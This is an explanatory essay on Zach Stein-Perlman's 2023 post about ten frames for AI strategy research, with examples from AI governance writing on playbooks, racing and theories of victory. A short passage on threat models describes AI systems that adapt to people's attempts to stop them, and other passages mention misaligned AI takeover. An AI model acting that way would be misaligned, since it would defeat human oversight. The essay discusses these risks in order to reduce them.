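# Zach Stein-Perlman's "Framing AI Strategy" and ways of breaking down strategy questions

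## The post, its terms and its ten frames

AI strategy is research into what people, companies and governments could do to make the development and use of artificial intelligence go better. Researchers in the field usually take up one question at a time, such as how a government might regulate large AI models or when AI as capable as a human is likely to arrive. *Framing AI strategy* (2023), by Zach Stein-Perlman, is about the earlier step of deciding which questions to take up and where to begin on them. He describes ten ways to do this, which he calls frames.

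The post appeared on 6 February 2023 on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group that Katja Grace and Paul Christiano started in 2014. The group began as an experimental project that used structured arguments to prioritize philanthropic causes, and it later turned to the risks of AI. It studies trends in AI and computer hardware, brains and evolution, good forecasting practice and the opinions of people who work in AI. AI Impacts also runs a wiki, where Stein-Perlman put the post's lists of actions open to states and AI companies so that others could improve them. The post also appeared on LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place, and on the EA Forum, which serves the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers.

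Stein-Perlman wrote for people already in the field. He advises readers to focus on the sections about approaches they don't already use, and he leaves a fair amount of shorthand unexplained, such as "CEV" (coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal about what a very powerful AI should aim for). The audience was probably small, since this post has 16 points on the EA Forum, compared with 128 for his post announcing the launch of AI Lab Watch in April 2024.

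On his website AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman listed actions that leading AI companies could take to improve safety and graded the companies on them. He described the project as unfunded and "just me" in *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (Stein-Perlman, 2024). In 2025 he redid the scorecard from scratch (AI Lab Watch, *I made a new safety scorecard*). By September 2026 his LessWrong profile listed the site as past work and gave his occupation as prioritization research for longtermist philanthropy, which means working out where donors who care about the very long-run future should give.

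### Strategy, actors and frames

Stein-Perlman uses "strategy" to mean doing research "to inform interventions to achieve a particular goal", whereas the word usually means a plan. In his sense, a plan is one possible product of strategy, alongside forecasts, lists of options and causal accounts of a danger. He includes forecasting and the research side of governance, but excludes carrying out the interventions, gaining resources and bringing new people into the field, all of which he treats as complements to strategy. Under this definition, an analyst who works out which export rule would do the most good is doing strategy, but the official who drafts the rule and gets it adopted is not.

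Stein-Perlman defines AI strategy as strategy "from the perspective that AI is important", aimed at interventions that make AI go better. He assumes that AI is important and doesn't argue for it in the post. He also doesn't define "better", though his lists of possible actions give some idea of what he means. He wrote the lists mostly with alignment in mind (getting AI systems to pursue what people want them to pursue), and to a lesser extent misuse, and he grants that more ordinary risks may matter too. Someone mainly worried about unemployment or surveillance could probably use most of the same frames with different examples.

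Any intervention has to go through an actor, meaning a person, company, state or group whose decisions affect how AI goes. Stein-Perlman's list includes AI companies, states (especially the United States), the firms that supply computing power, non-governmental organizations that set standards, and the communities concerned with AI risk and effective altruism. An actor can also be a loose group with no leadership, such as machine-learning researchers, and he thinks it could be valuable to find things they might do, individually or together. In a footnote he suggests thinking separately about "a lab with a substantial lead", or about all the major labs collectively. Considering a leading lab separately is useful because a company two years ahead of its rivals can take a pause that it probably could not take if they were level with it.

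An analytic frame is a "conceptual orientation" that makes some aspects of an issue stand out. It includes cues about what needs understanding and how to approach it, what one's goals and responsibilities are, what role to see oneself in, what to pay attention to, and what to ignore. Different frames lead a researcher to ignore different things. Suppose she wants to study the theft of an AI model from the company that built it. If she starts by modeling the threat, she will trace how a thief gets in and what happens afterwards. If she starts with one actor, such as a national standards body, she will consider theft only where a standard could prevent it, and ignore whatever the body cannot affect. Both approaches are sensible. A frame should be judged by whether it turns up something worth doing, since it is not a claim about the world.

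Stein-Perlman also uses "frame" in a second sense, common in the study of media and politics, to mean a lens through which people interpret the world. A speech or a newspaper article can contain a frame of this kind. Officials who see AI as a matter of national security, for example, will tend to notice rivals and secrets, while those who see it as another Silicon Valley product will tend to notice start-ups and jobs. Stein-Perlman points to Robert Entman's 1993 article *Framing* for the academic literature. Both kinds of frame steer attention, but a strategist chooses an analytic frame to guide her own research, whereas she finds a communication frame in an audience and may want to change it. The entry on his list called "memes and frames" is an analytic frame for studying communication frames.

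### The ten frames

The table follows the order of the post. Stein-Perlman does not give a clear question and output for every frame, so several entries condense a paragraph or more of his text into a line.

| Frame | Question to start from | What the work yields |
|---|---|---|
| Make a plan | Which actors can anyone influence, what could they do, what should they do, and how could someone get them to do it? | A plan for those actors, or a playbook that matches a plan to each state of the world |
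| Affordances | What good actions would an actor be willing to take once somebody pointed them out? | New options to put to actors, and lists of the kinds of thing they can do |
| Intermediate goals | What is worth pursuing because it helps make AI go better, and is specific enough to act on? | Goals that people can work toward and donors can fund |
| Threat modeling | How exactly would a particular harm come about? | A causal model of the harm, with the points at which someone could intervene |
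| Theories of victory | What does a future that goes well look like, and what makes it go well? | Conditions for success, and ways to bring them about |
| Tactics and policy development | Given a goal, what would achieve it in the messy real world? | Concrete policies and tactics |
| Memes and frames | Which attitudes would lead people to better decisions if they spread? | Ideas worth spreading, ideas worth stifling, and ways to do either |
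| Exploration, world-modeling and forecasting | What about the world and the future would it help to understand, even with no goal or actor in mind yet? | Forecasts, useful concepts, a map of the landscape |
| Nearcasting | What should people do if powerful AI arrives in a world much like today's, and how will the real world differ from that one? | Concrete predictions and actions, and a list of the differences that matter |
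| Leverage | In which possible futures, and on which decisions, does a unit of work do the most good? | Priorities for research and for interventions |

Stein-Perlman writes that some frames are comprehensive approaches to strategy, while others are components of it or prompts for thinking about one aspect. He does not say which are which. Going by his descriptions, making a plan could occupy a whole research program, while tactics and policy development takes a goal and a model of the world as given. Nearcasting is harder to classify because it is more an assumption than a method. After making the assumption, the researcher asks about goals, actions and interventions, which other frames cover.

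The frames can also build on one another, and a single chain of reasoning can use half of them. Technical research on how AI systems fail can give a causal model of some danger. The strategist sets aside the engineering detail and keeps the features that matter for decisions. Those features may show which conditions would avert the harm, or which intermediate goals would help, and from there she can look for affordances, policies and a plan. Theories of victory and tactics overlap almost to the point of duplication. Under both, Stein-Perlman has the strategist look for necessary and sufficient conditions for success and then ask how to bring them about. They seem to differ mainly in scale, since theories of victory concern a whole future and tactics concern a single goal.

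The post also covers its frames unevenly. Most of it is about how to do strategy. Only the sections on affordances and leverage go some way into AI itself; the first lists actions, and the second gives a tentative set of rules for weighting possible futures. Stein-Perlman could refer readers to existing work on threat modeling, policy and nearcasting, but he says he knows of no great public source, or no other public write-up at all, on intermediate goals, theories of victory, memes and frames, or leverage. His sections on those four are therefore closer to a first attempt than to a survey.

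### Starting from a goal or from a lever

In a follow-up comment under the post, Stein-Perlman illustrates how the starting point affects the analysis. A strategist can start from a goal, such as "slow China", or from a lever, meaning a tool that an actor already has, such as "immigration policy". The two approaches produce different classifications of the options. Starting from a goal leaves the strategist unsure how the actor could reach it, while starting from a lever leaves the strategist unsure what the actor could do with it.

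He gives only the two labels, but they can be illustrated with the United States government. If the goal is to slow Chinese AI development, its options include restricting exports of advanced chips, limiting American investment in Chinese AI companies, tightening security at American AI companies to reduce theft, and drawing Chinese researchers abroad. Immigration policy appears in this list only as a means of attracting those researchers.

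A strategist could instead start with immigration policy. The government could ease visas for all AI researchers, or only for those who work on safety. It could also screen applicants for ties to foreign intelligence services, or make a visa depend on the employer meeting some safety standard. Several of these options have little to do with China, so a strategist working down from "slow China" would have had no reason to think of them.

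A single policy can also look different from the two ends. Easier visas for Chinese AI researchers are a clear gain to someone listing ways to slow China. But someone listing all the effects of those visas will notice that the researchers go on working on AI in California, which speeds up American development. Whether that is a drawback depends on whether the aim was to slow China or to slow AI, which the goal as first written did not specify.

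Starting from levers can also mislead, since people tend to find uses for a tool they already have, whether or not those uses are worth much. Stein-Perlman's advice in the comment is to try both ways. In the post, he treats reasoning backwards from goals to actions as the standard approach and offers the search for affordances as a possible complement. He goes further in a footnote about unusual abilities, where he says that someone with a magical superpower should start from the power and ask how to make the most of it, rather than do strategy as usual and then apply the power to whatever goals result. He thinks the same reasoning can help an organization or community to the extent that it has distinctive abilities.

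### Stated limits and the follow-up comment

Stein-Perlman labels the post "exploratory, brainstormy" and warns that its sections overlap. He says he has not tried to build an ontology of frames (a systematic account of what kinds there are and how they relate), compare the frames, or argue about how the AI strategy community should prioritize among them, though all of these seem to him like reasonable things for someone to do. He expects that a similar post on AI governance would overlap substantially with this one, and does not know whether an equivalent for technical safety research would make sense.

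Stein-Perlman explains what many of the frames are good for. Nearcasting helps researchers make concrete predictions and forces them to notice how they expect the future to differ from the present. Intermediate goals help because "make AI go better" is too vague to act on. He is more guarded about his lists of actions. Reading them may help someone notice good tactics, but a list of familiar actions is unlikely to include innovative ones, which are not yet part of an actor's behavior.

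Remarks like these give a reader a reason to use a particular frame. They are less help to someone with three months and no fixed topic who is choosing between nearcasting and modeling a threat. Stein-Perlman never applies two frames to the same problem and compares the results, and the order of his list is not a ranking. His section on leverage discusses how to prioritize among possible futures and decisions, but not among the frames.

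His follow-up comment, last updated on 23 May 2023, mostly lists further reading, some of it for frames on which he had found little in February. He adds a 2023 survey by Rethink Priorities, a research organization, for intermediate goals, and *Weight by Impact*, by the LessWrong writer Vaniver, for leverage. He also adds Eugene Bardach's *Things Governments Do*, which catalogs government action without reference to AI, for affordances. Another addition is an example from Alex Gray, the source of his definition of an affordance. In this example, AI companies are unlikely to create a windfall clause, a promise to share their profits if AI makes those profits enormous, but can adopt one fairly easily once it exists.

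The comment also describes the one substantial change he would probably make if he were rewriting the post, which is to discuss object-level frames, or strategic perspectives. These are ways of seeing the AI situation itself rather than ways of researching it. They too make parts of a situation stand out, and he thinks they can be useful even if they aren't true, or aren't the kind of thing that can be true. As an example, he cites Matthijs Maas's work on such perspectives, which the original post listed only among related sources. The addition would have filled a gap, because a list of research methods has no obvious place for disagreements about the AI situation itself. Two researchers can both use threat modeling and give opposite advice because one sees AI development as a contest between states and the other sees it as an industrial accident in the making.

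## Starting from actors: plans and possible actions, and how others used the lists

The first two frames in the post start from the people and organizations that might act on a strategist's conclusions. Stein-Perlman's approach to making a plan begins with identifying actors, or kinds of actor, that someone could influence. For each one, the strategist works out what actions it could take, which would be good, what its incentives are, and how to get it to act better.

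A company that rents out computing power, for example, could refuse customers who want to train very large AI models, report them to the government, or keep records of who they are. Refusing might do the most good, but the company would lose some of its biggest customers, who could go to a rival. Keeping records is cheap, so a strategist might settle for that and look for a law or industry standard that would bind all providers. Stein-Perlman adds "if relevant" to the step about incentives, presumably because some actors already want to do the right thing and only need the idea.

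The strategist can also start from decisions, choosing important ones she has some chance of affecting and then asking how to affect them. This seems better suited to cases where nobody knows yet who will decide. For example, if a model fails a safety test halfway through training, somebody will have to decide whether to continue, whichever company is training it.

Stein-Perlman judges a plan by how much trying to implement it would improve important decisions, in expectation. This is a more demanding standard than asking how good the world would be if everyone followed the plan. For example, a treaty that would end the danger if every state signed it can still be a bad plan if no state signs and the attempt exhausts the diplomats' patience.

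Eli Lifland, a forecaster who commented on a draft of the post, thinks it often helps to be even more specific and pick one person whose actions the work should inform. This makes the goal concrete, and what helps one person is often a good proxy for what would help others. The researcher can also ask that person whether the work was informative, and adjust it. Stein-Perlman agrees in the special case where the person acts optimally on the information she has. But he thinks most people will predictably act worse than their information allows, so someone should also try to improve their actions in ways other than informing them. He also thinks most people will misjudge which subjects they most need to know about.

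The second reservation limits what Lifland's feedback can show. An official who asks for a briefing on chip exports may be pleased with it even if she needed one on the theft of models. The researcher can learn from her answers whether the briefing was clear and usable, but probably not whether it was on the right subject.

### Playbooks

A plan may suit only some circumstances, so Stein-Perlman suggests aiming for a playbook, which is "something like a function" from states of the world to plans. Strictly, a playbook assigns a plan to each set of observations a planner might make about the world. A single plan is the special case where the playbook assigns the same plan whatever the planner observes.

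The inputs have to be observations because nobody sees the whole state of the world. Suppose a company can't tell whether its closest rival is a year behind or a month behind. Its playbook has to give the same plan in both cases. The company can look for a plan that does tolerably well either way, or it can try to find out which is true.

Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, offers something close to a playbook, in which the choice of plan depends mainly on political will. There are five plans, despite the title. Plan A needs strong international cooperation, and gives the world about ten years for safety work and a slow, controlled increase in AI capabilities. In Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years. In Plan C, the leading AI company has only its own lead of two to nine months to work on the problem. Plan D assumes that institutions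 barely support the work, so a small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power. In Plan E, almost nobody is making a dedicated effort, and the main task is to increase political will.

The comparison with a function fits Plan E awkwardly, because a function takes the state of the world as given, but people who carry out Plan E well will change that state and should then move to Plan D or C. Each actor would also need its own version of the playbook, because the plans need different people to act. A diplomat has little to do in Plan D, and a safety team can't bring about Plan A by itself.

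A later roadmap covers one branch in more detail. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, it describes what a responsible AI company should ideally focus on in a Plan C scenario. It also includes many notes, in effect a smaller playbook within that plan, on which decisions should change if events don't go as expected.

Stein-Perlman's playbooks match plans to circumstances, but Holden Karnofsky uses the word for a set of helpful interventions. In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, he prefers "playbook" to "plan" because "plan" suggests that failure is nearly certain unless people meet several difficult goals, whereas he thinks there is a nontrivial chance of avoiding an AI takeover even without much further effort. He lists four interventions, any of which can improve the odds: alignment research, standards and monitoring, successful but careful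 AI projects, and information security.

### Affordances and the lists

The planning procedure assumes that the strategist can say what an actor could do, and the second frame is about answering that question better. Stein-Perlman defines affordances as "possible partial future actions that could be communicated to relevant actors", provided the actors would then take similar actions. He credits the definition to a personal communication from Alex Gray in December 2022. Under this definition, even an excellent idea is not an affordance for an actor who would reject it, and researchers don't need to point out ideas the actor already has.

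Stein-Perlman looks for possible actions because he thinks there are probably great ones that actors would happily take but would not think of. Katja Grace, in a comment on the draft, guesses that people notice only a small set of the things they could do, mostly because they have seen others do them. Her example from technology safety is the 1975 Asilomar Conference, where biologists discussed precautions for recombinant DNA research. People worried about other technologies can now think of doing "something like the Asilomar Conference". She adds that who does something first often matters little, because a generally useful idea appeals to many different people.

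Gray's example of the windfall clause fits this well. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues worked out the clause in a 2020 paper, and Matthijs Maas (2023), in *Advanced AI governance*, a literature review for the Institute for Law & AI, lists it among the ways AI companies can cooperate. A company that wants to share its profits can therefore start from a finished proposal, but even a good proposal doesn't remove the incentive to keep the money.

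To find an actor's affordances, Stein-Perlman recommends understanding how the actor thinks and looking at it from outside to notice its blind spots. He also suggests listing the kinds of action the actor can take, then looking for creative new plans within the list. He made two such lists because he had not seen anything like them.

The list for states has eleven main entries:

- **Legal power at home:** regulating and investigating violations, taking property, nationalizing companies.
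- **Building things up:** doing or funding research, including projects on the scale of Manhattan or Apollo, and acquiring military and cyber capabilities.
- **Helping or harming others:** supporting particular people, companies or states, or disrupting and attacking them abroad.
- **Changing beliefs:** sharing information, making it salient, or expressing attitudes that others will follow.
- **Dealing with others:** negotiating, signing contracts and treaties, setting standards, and making unilateral declarations, which he marks as less important.

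The list for AI companies is much longer. It covers which systems to build and deploy, whether to publish research that advances everyone's capabilities, and how much alignment research to do. Companies can also try to take on the "alignment tax", the extra burden of making a system aligned. They can coordinate to avoid risky systems, be transparent with each other or an outside auditor, merge, commit to stop and assist another company, or try to influence the public and politicians. Internally, they can improve security and the attitudes of leaders and researchers, and plan both for alignment and for what to do with powerful AI afterwards. They can also acquire money, hardware, talent and data. The last entry is "pivotal acts or processes", meaning actions large enough to decide whether the world gets through the danger.

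These are things companies can do or choose not to do, and Stein-Perlman does not recommend all of them. The list includes both interpretability research and drawing more investment into big AI projects.

Stein-Perlman himself raises the objection that the method's lists of familiar actions leave out innovative ones. He replies that lists of what similar actors did in the past might illustrate what is possible, and that people who understand the entries well, or expand and reframe them, may notice opportunities.

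The objection seems strongest against lists of specific actions. Stein-Perlman mostly lists kinds of action, and a new action can fall under a kind already listed. The windfall clause was new, but the entry "effectively commit to share upsides" would have covered it. However, most of the work was in writing the clause, and an entry that broad doesn't show how to do that.

Grace's point also suggests that if people adopt options because they have seen them, a public list risks spreading bad options along with good ones. Stein-Perlman's later post *Slowing AI* (2023) leaves out some interventions that seem to him both unpromising and norm-violating. It does not discuss what should happen to options that are promising for one actor but dangerous in the hands of another.

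### Changing what actors believe

An actor may know its options and still choose badly because of its attitudes. The "memes and frames" frame deals with this problem. For Stein-Perlman, a meme can be agreement with a specific claim, a sense that some project is shameful or some idea respectable, or a tendency to pay more attention to something. A good meme would improve decisions if people accepted it and is feasible to spread. One of his candidates is that AI is powerful but not robust. He might want to stifle the meme "we need a Manhattan Project for AI", even though he lists such a project among the things states can do.

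The two requirements can conflict. Stein-Perlman suggests, for example, that the idea that AI could be misused may be easy to understand and unlikely to be misunderstood in a disastrous way, but less valuable to spread than the idea of misalignment.

The beliefs it would be good for people to hold also depend on who they are. Stein-Perlman thinks this is mostly because different claims are relevant to different groups. Claims about a particular US government intervention, for example, matter to policy people but hardly at all to machine-learning researchers. But he also thinks different attitudes may be best for different groups. He suggests that it might be good if machine-learning researchers found AI "totally terrifying" but bad if policy people did. He gives no reason, but one might be that fear would make researchers slow down but could lead officials to start a race.

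This is the most uncomfortable part of the frame, because it means choosing which beliefs to spread by their effects, and the post does not separately require those beliefs to be true. Audiences also overlap, since officials read what researchers publish. An official who learns that someone chose a calmer message for her has good reason to discount the next one.

### An example: agreeing to model evaluations

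In April 2023, Stein-Perlman wrote that one currently promising plan was to develop evaluations of AI models and get the leading companies to agree to them. These evaluations test whether a model is dangerous, for instance whether it can help with a serious cyberattack. He asks how the plan can help slow AI, how others can support it and which conditions would help enable it, and which further interventions it makes possible. He calls the post underdeveloped and does not answer these questions directly, but his list of interventions contains much of an answer.

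Evaluations appear in three places on that list. They help companies find out which of their systems are risky. They help companies coordinate, since a test result can give all of them the same reason to stop. They also give regulators something to require, and rules based on evaluations can apply mainly to the riskier systems. For support, he lists auditing, whistleblowing and making companies' attitudes to risk common knowledge. He explains in a footnote that transparency lets actors coordinate without having to trust each other.

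The plan looks weakest on incentives when put through the planning procedure. A company that stops after a bad result loses ground unless its rivals stop too. Stein-Perlman notes that it isn't obvious why a company would slow down if and only if that made others slow down, and says he would like a better account of racing. He writes only that how to affect the decisions of companies and governments "depends on who you are".

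The plan also depends on the tests. In discussing Google's safety plan, *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* gives two conditions that apply to any plan of this type. Someone must be able to tell what level of capability is dangerous, and the evaluations must reveal dangerous capabilities if the model has them. The discussion also includes a third condition, that there will be enough time to develop protective measures once the stronger capabilities appear.

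Parts of the plan came about quickly. Maas records that in September 2023 the evaluation group ARC Evals, later renamed METR, proposed "responsible scaling policies", which tie a company's safety measures to what its models can do, and that Anthropic published one that month. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a coordinated version the same month, in which developers would pause together when evaluations identify hazardous capabilities. Their version is closer to the agreement Stein-Perlman had in mind, because a company's own policy doesn't bind its rivals.

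### Who used the lists

The wiki page *Affordances for states* (2023) went up on 25 January 2023, twelve days before the post. Stein-Perlman made the last recorded edit on 7 May 2023. The page has the same eleven entries as the post, and the only difference in substance is that it drops the label "less important" from unilateral declarations.

Stein-Perlman cited the lists in his own later work. *Slowing AI* points to the affordances section among other collections of levers. *Ideas for AI labs*, a reading list he dated July 2023, does the same, and he remarks there that his own list "may be more desiderata-y than lever-y". He seems to mean that some entries describe desired results, such as a better culture, rather than tools for achieving them. On the same page he calls a 100-idea survey by Schuett and colleagues the best collection of ideas for AI companies.

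The main use by someone else is in Maas's review of November 2023. Its notes contain four citations and three acknowledgments:

| Note | Subject of the passage | Use of Stein-Perlman's work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The whole review | Thanks him, among many others, for comments and input |
| 543 | Levers inside AI companies | Cites the wiki list for companies, among other overviews |
| 558 | Company policies for slowing or pausing capability research | Thanks him for the suggestion |
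| 587 | General levers of governments | Cites the wiki list for states |
| 685 | Educating researchers about AI risk | Thanks him for the suggestion |
| 712 | Scenarios of successful AI policy | Cites the post |
| 738 | Collections of policy proposals | Cites his list of lists of government policy ideas |

Maas's citation of the post itself fits only loosely, since the post describes how to think about successful futures but doesn't set one out. When he mentions spreading memes, he cites a 2019 talk by Jade Leung instead.

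Maas's own scheme covers similar topics in three steps. He first maps the key actors, from AI companies and chip suppliers to courts, standards bodies and the media. He then lists each actor's levers of governance, the tools it can use to shape the outcome of AI development, the conditions around it, or other key actors' decisions. Finally, he covers pathways to influence, the ways other people can get a key actor to use its levers or not to use them. For example, a board's authority to pause research is a lever. One pathway to its use is for employees to put their warnings in writing, which makes the company more likely to be liable in court and so more cautious.

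Levers correspond roughly to the question of what an actor could do, and pathways to the question of how to make it act better. Maas goes into much more detail on both. Stein-Perlman has a single entry for regulation, while Maas separates the levers of legislatures, executives, courts, expert agencies and foreign ministries, and adds some specific to the United States, the European Union, China and the United Kingdom. He also says that such a map isn't enough to decide which actor to approach or which lever to use. A strategist needs an account of how near-term actions lead to long-term results to make that decision.

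Stein-Perlman was already citing a draft of Maas's section on levers in April 2023, and put it ahead of his own list, so the resemblance is not evidence that Maas built on the post. The two men were also exchanging suggestions, so Maas's citations don't show that a stranger found the lists useful.

There is little other evidence that people used the lists. The only comment on the LessWrong copy is Stein-Perlman's own, and the EA Forum copy shows none. A web search for the title finds only copies of the post, though such a search would miss footnote citations like Maas's.

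## Starting from outcomes: goals, threats and accounts of success

A strategist can also start from outcomes and ask later who should act. Four of Stein-Perlman's frames work this way. Threat modeling starts from a future that goes badly, and theories of victory start from one that goes well. The strategist can use either to identify which intermediate goals are worth pursuing. Tactics and policy development is then the search for measures that would achieve those goals.

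### From a threat to a measure

A threat model traces the steps that lead to a harm. In a simple model of terrorists using AI to make a biological weapon, a company trains an AI system on a lot of dangerous biology and publishes the system for anyone to download. A terrorist group gets help from it, orders DNA from a supplier, makes a pathogen and releases it. To prevent this, the company could leave the dangerous material out of the training data or decide not to publish the system, and the supplier could screen its orders.

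If the attack needs every one of these steps, blocking any one of them prevents it. But the group may have another way to complete a step. For example, it could steal the system from a company that never published it, so not publishing helps only if the company also has good security. Screening DNA orders works whether the group downloaded the system or stole it, so "all DNA suppliers screen their orders" is a promising intermediate goal.

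The next task is to find a measure that achieves the goal. Stein-Perlman asks what would cause success, which of those possibilities are tractable, and how they could become more likely. A law requiring suppliers to screen would be simple but would not bind foreign suppliers. A government could press some of them to screen by refusing research grants to laboratories that buy from suppliers that don't.

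Theories of victory go through similar steps but start from success. Suppose success means that developers align their powerful systems. They will do so if the alignment tax is less than the maximum they will accept. One intermediate goal is therefore to lower the tax, which technical research can do. Another is to raise the maximum developers will accept, which regulation or persuasion can do.

A threat model can fail because one of its steps is unexplained. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this point about scenarios in which an AI system adapts to people's attempts to stop it. Being good at technical problems doesn't guarantee the ability to adapt in this way, so these scenarios need an explanation of where it comes from. Large errors can happen without any planning against human opposition, and a strategist who models only scheming systems will miss them.

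Even an accurate threat model can mislead, because a measure that counters one threat may worsen another. Stein-Perlman mentions a related project, assessing all the threats in some class. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, do something like this for four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. The ratings are their own judgments. They work at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and favor an eventual international halt. "Bad lock-in" means the world gets stuck with harmful values or conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship.

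| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt: countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development, and eventually use them | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project: the US government races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch: companies carry on with little government intervention | High | High | Mid | Mid |
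| Threat of Sabotage: countries slow AI development by threatening to sabotage each other's projects | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

Barnett and Scher consider a US national project unacceptably dangerous because of the risks in the three columns other than misuse. Someone who had modeled only misuse would see nothing wrong with the project, because it could keep powerful systems away from terrorists.

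### The race example

The post's example of finding new conditions for success is about racing. People commonly assume that companies naturally race to build the most capable AI, because whoever gets there first gains a great deal. If so, success seems to require either that the right company wins or that somebody holds all of them back.

Stein-Perlman asks whether winning the race is good for the winner. On some views it isn't, presumably because the winner is likely to lose control of what it has built and suffer with everyone else. He guesses that companies that appreciate the risk shouldn't race, and that those that don't will. AI companies appreciating the risk therefore becomes one of the conditions for success. A strategist who had been trying to keep a careful company ahead might instead try to convince all the companies of the danger, for example by demonstrating it. Stein-Perlman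 also suggests that "powerful actors are incentivized to race for highly capable AI" may be a harmful meme, which makes sense if believing in the race helps cause it.

The argument depends on the premise that winning is bad even for the winner, which many people would reject. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes an opposing doctrine, in which advanced AI would give the winner new weapons and a decisive advantage over everyone else. It cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks a lead of only months could be decisive. A government that believes this and expects to keep control of its AI has a strong reason to race. The disagreement is mostly about how likely the winner is to keep control.

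Racing can also make sense when winning is bad, if losing is worse. In an invented example, each of two companies values a world where neither builds powerful AI at 60, one where it builds the AI and keeps control at 100, one where its rival does so at 20, and loss of control at 0. Whichever company builds the AI has an even chance of losing control.

If the rival holds back, building is worth 50 (half of 100), so the company does better by holding back too, which is worth 60. If the rival builds, holding back is worth only 10 (half of 20), while racing, with an equal chance of coming first, is worth 30. Even if haste raised the chance of losing control to 80 percent, racing would be worth 12, still slightly more than holding back.

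Both companies in this example fully appreciate the risk and would prefer that nobody built the AI, but they will race anyway if each expects the other to. Appreciating the risk is therefore enough to stop them only if loss of control is close to certain, because then there is almost nothing to win. Otherwise, each company also needs good reason to believe that the other will stop, so the strategist should add inspections or a binding agreement to her intermediate goals.

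The companies' own actions provide some evidence for this. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Two years later, Barnett and Scher observed that all three companies were explicitly aiming for systems that outperform people at most cognitive tasks. Signing a statement is weak evidence of how seriously someone takes a risk, but together these facts suggest that "appreciates AI risk" is too loose a condition to plan around.

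### Goals that might do harm

Pursuing an intermediate goal can make things worse, even if the goal is clear and achievable. In 2021, Luke Muehlhauser, who led AI governance grantmaking at Open Philanthropy, wrote that the field lacked the "strategic clarity and forecasting ability" to know which intermediate goals were good value for money, or even net positive. If the field knew which goals were worth pursuing, he said, funders could support anyone who pursued them effectively, whether or not they cared about the very long-run future. Stein-Perlman quotes this complaint and calls the lack of specific goals a bottleneck on useful work.

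Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced people in the field. He found very little consensus, even on whether faster AI progress raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe. Without knowing that, nobody can tell whether a goal such as "slow AI progress" is helpful or harmful.

The same uncertainty affects more modest goals. In *What success looks like* (2022), Hobbhahn, Räuker and colleagues suggest an international fund that holds stock in the most important AI companies, so that all the countries in it gain if AI goes well, which might help them cooperate. But they warn that countries with a financial stake in AI might become less interested in costly safety regulation.

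Open Philanthropy commissioned Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, which cites Muehlhauser's complaint as its motivation. In October and November 2022, the researchers sent it to 229 people they had reason to think were knowledgeable about AI governance from a longtermist perspective, and 107 (47 percent) responded. It asked respondents how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 potential goals, and which other goals they would suggest. It also asked for their theory of victory, their estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe from AI, and when they expected "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

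The survey defined an intermediate goal as one that is more specific and actionable than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less so than a particular intervention. Its examples from global health and development were better or cheaper malaria vaccines and higher literacy in sub-Saharan Africa. Stein-Perlman adds that "goal" sounds like something one either achieves or doesn't, but many useful goals, such as gaining influence, can be achieved to varying degrees.

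The authors, who post as MichaelA and MaxRa, announced the survey in March 2023 without results. Readers had to request access to a folder containing a summary, and were expected to follow a policy on sharing it. In July 2023 the authors opened the folder to anyone with the link, partly because their view of the risks and benefits had changed and partly because they had reached the limit on giving people access individually.

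The survey only partly addressed Muehlhauser's complaint. Its funding question was sensible, since respondents could object to funding a goal they thought did net harm. But the respondents belong to the field that, according to Muehlhauser, couldn't tell which goals were good, so their agreement might guide a funder without showing that they were right. The survey probably did more to make people aware of other options. The team at Rethink Priorities knew of two training programs that had put it on their reading lists, though they warned that it predated ChatGPT and might seem to have odd omissions.

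Asking for theories of victory in the same survey was useful because whether a goal helps often depends on the future one is aiming for. In *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) compare policy objectives across nine high-level views of how the world could get through the transition to powerful AI. They find that better cybersecurity at AI companies is desirable in almost all nine. A bigger American lead over China looks less valuable in visions that involve preserving an international balance of power. Muehlhauser's question may therefore have no single answer for a goal like the American lead.

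### What counts as success

When Stein-Perlman wrote that he knew of no great sources on theories of victory, he pointed to Hobbhahn and colleagues as an illustration. They sketch six futures in which transformative AI goes well:

1. Alignment turns out to be much easier than expected.
2. Many technical and governance measures work in combination, so that one catches what another misses.
3. An AI system causes a stock market crash, and governments respond with strict regulation that gives alignment research time to progress.
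4. The first transformative AI happens to be aligned, and its operators use it to work out how to align later ones.
5. The United States, China and other powers agree to restrict advanced AI development until an international project has an aligned system.
6. One government's project gets far enough ahead to invest heavily in safety and persuade others to stop.

The essay lists "catalysts", roughly intermediate goals, for each future. Red teaming (deliberately looking for ways a system can fail) appears under the second, third and sixth. No other catalyst appears under more than two, and the first future shares none with the rest. Someone who doesn't know which of these successful futures to hope for will find few goals here that help with most of them.

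The sketches are also vague about what happens after the danger passes. One commenter pointed out that the description of the first future omits who controls the aligned systems or what they should do with them. Another asked how stable these successes would be. Someone who appears to be one of the authors replied that the most realistic outcome might resemble today's situation with nuclear weapons "but on steroids", where a small disturbance could still bring everything down.

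The research group Convergence Analysis set a higher standard in *AI governance needs a theory of victory* (2024). It defines a theory of victory as an endgame plus a plausible, actionable strategy for reaching it. In the endgame, existential risk from AI is negligible, with an expected time to failure of at least several hundred years, and humanity can still choose its long-term future. The theory should also work in all plausible scenarios, so it will probably consist of several endgames and strategies for different circumstances.

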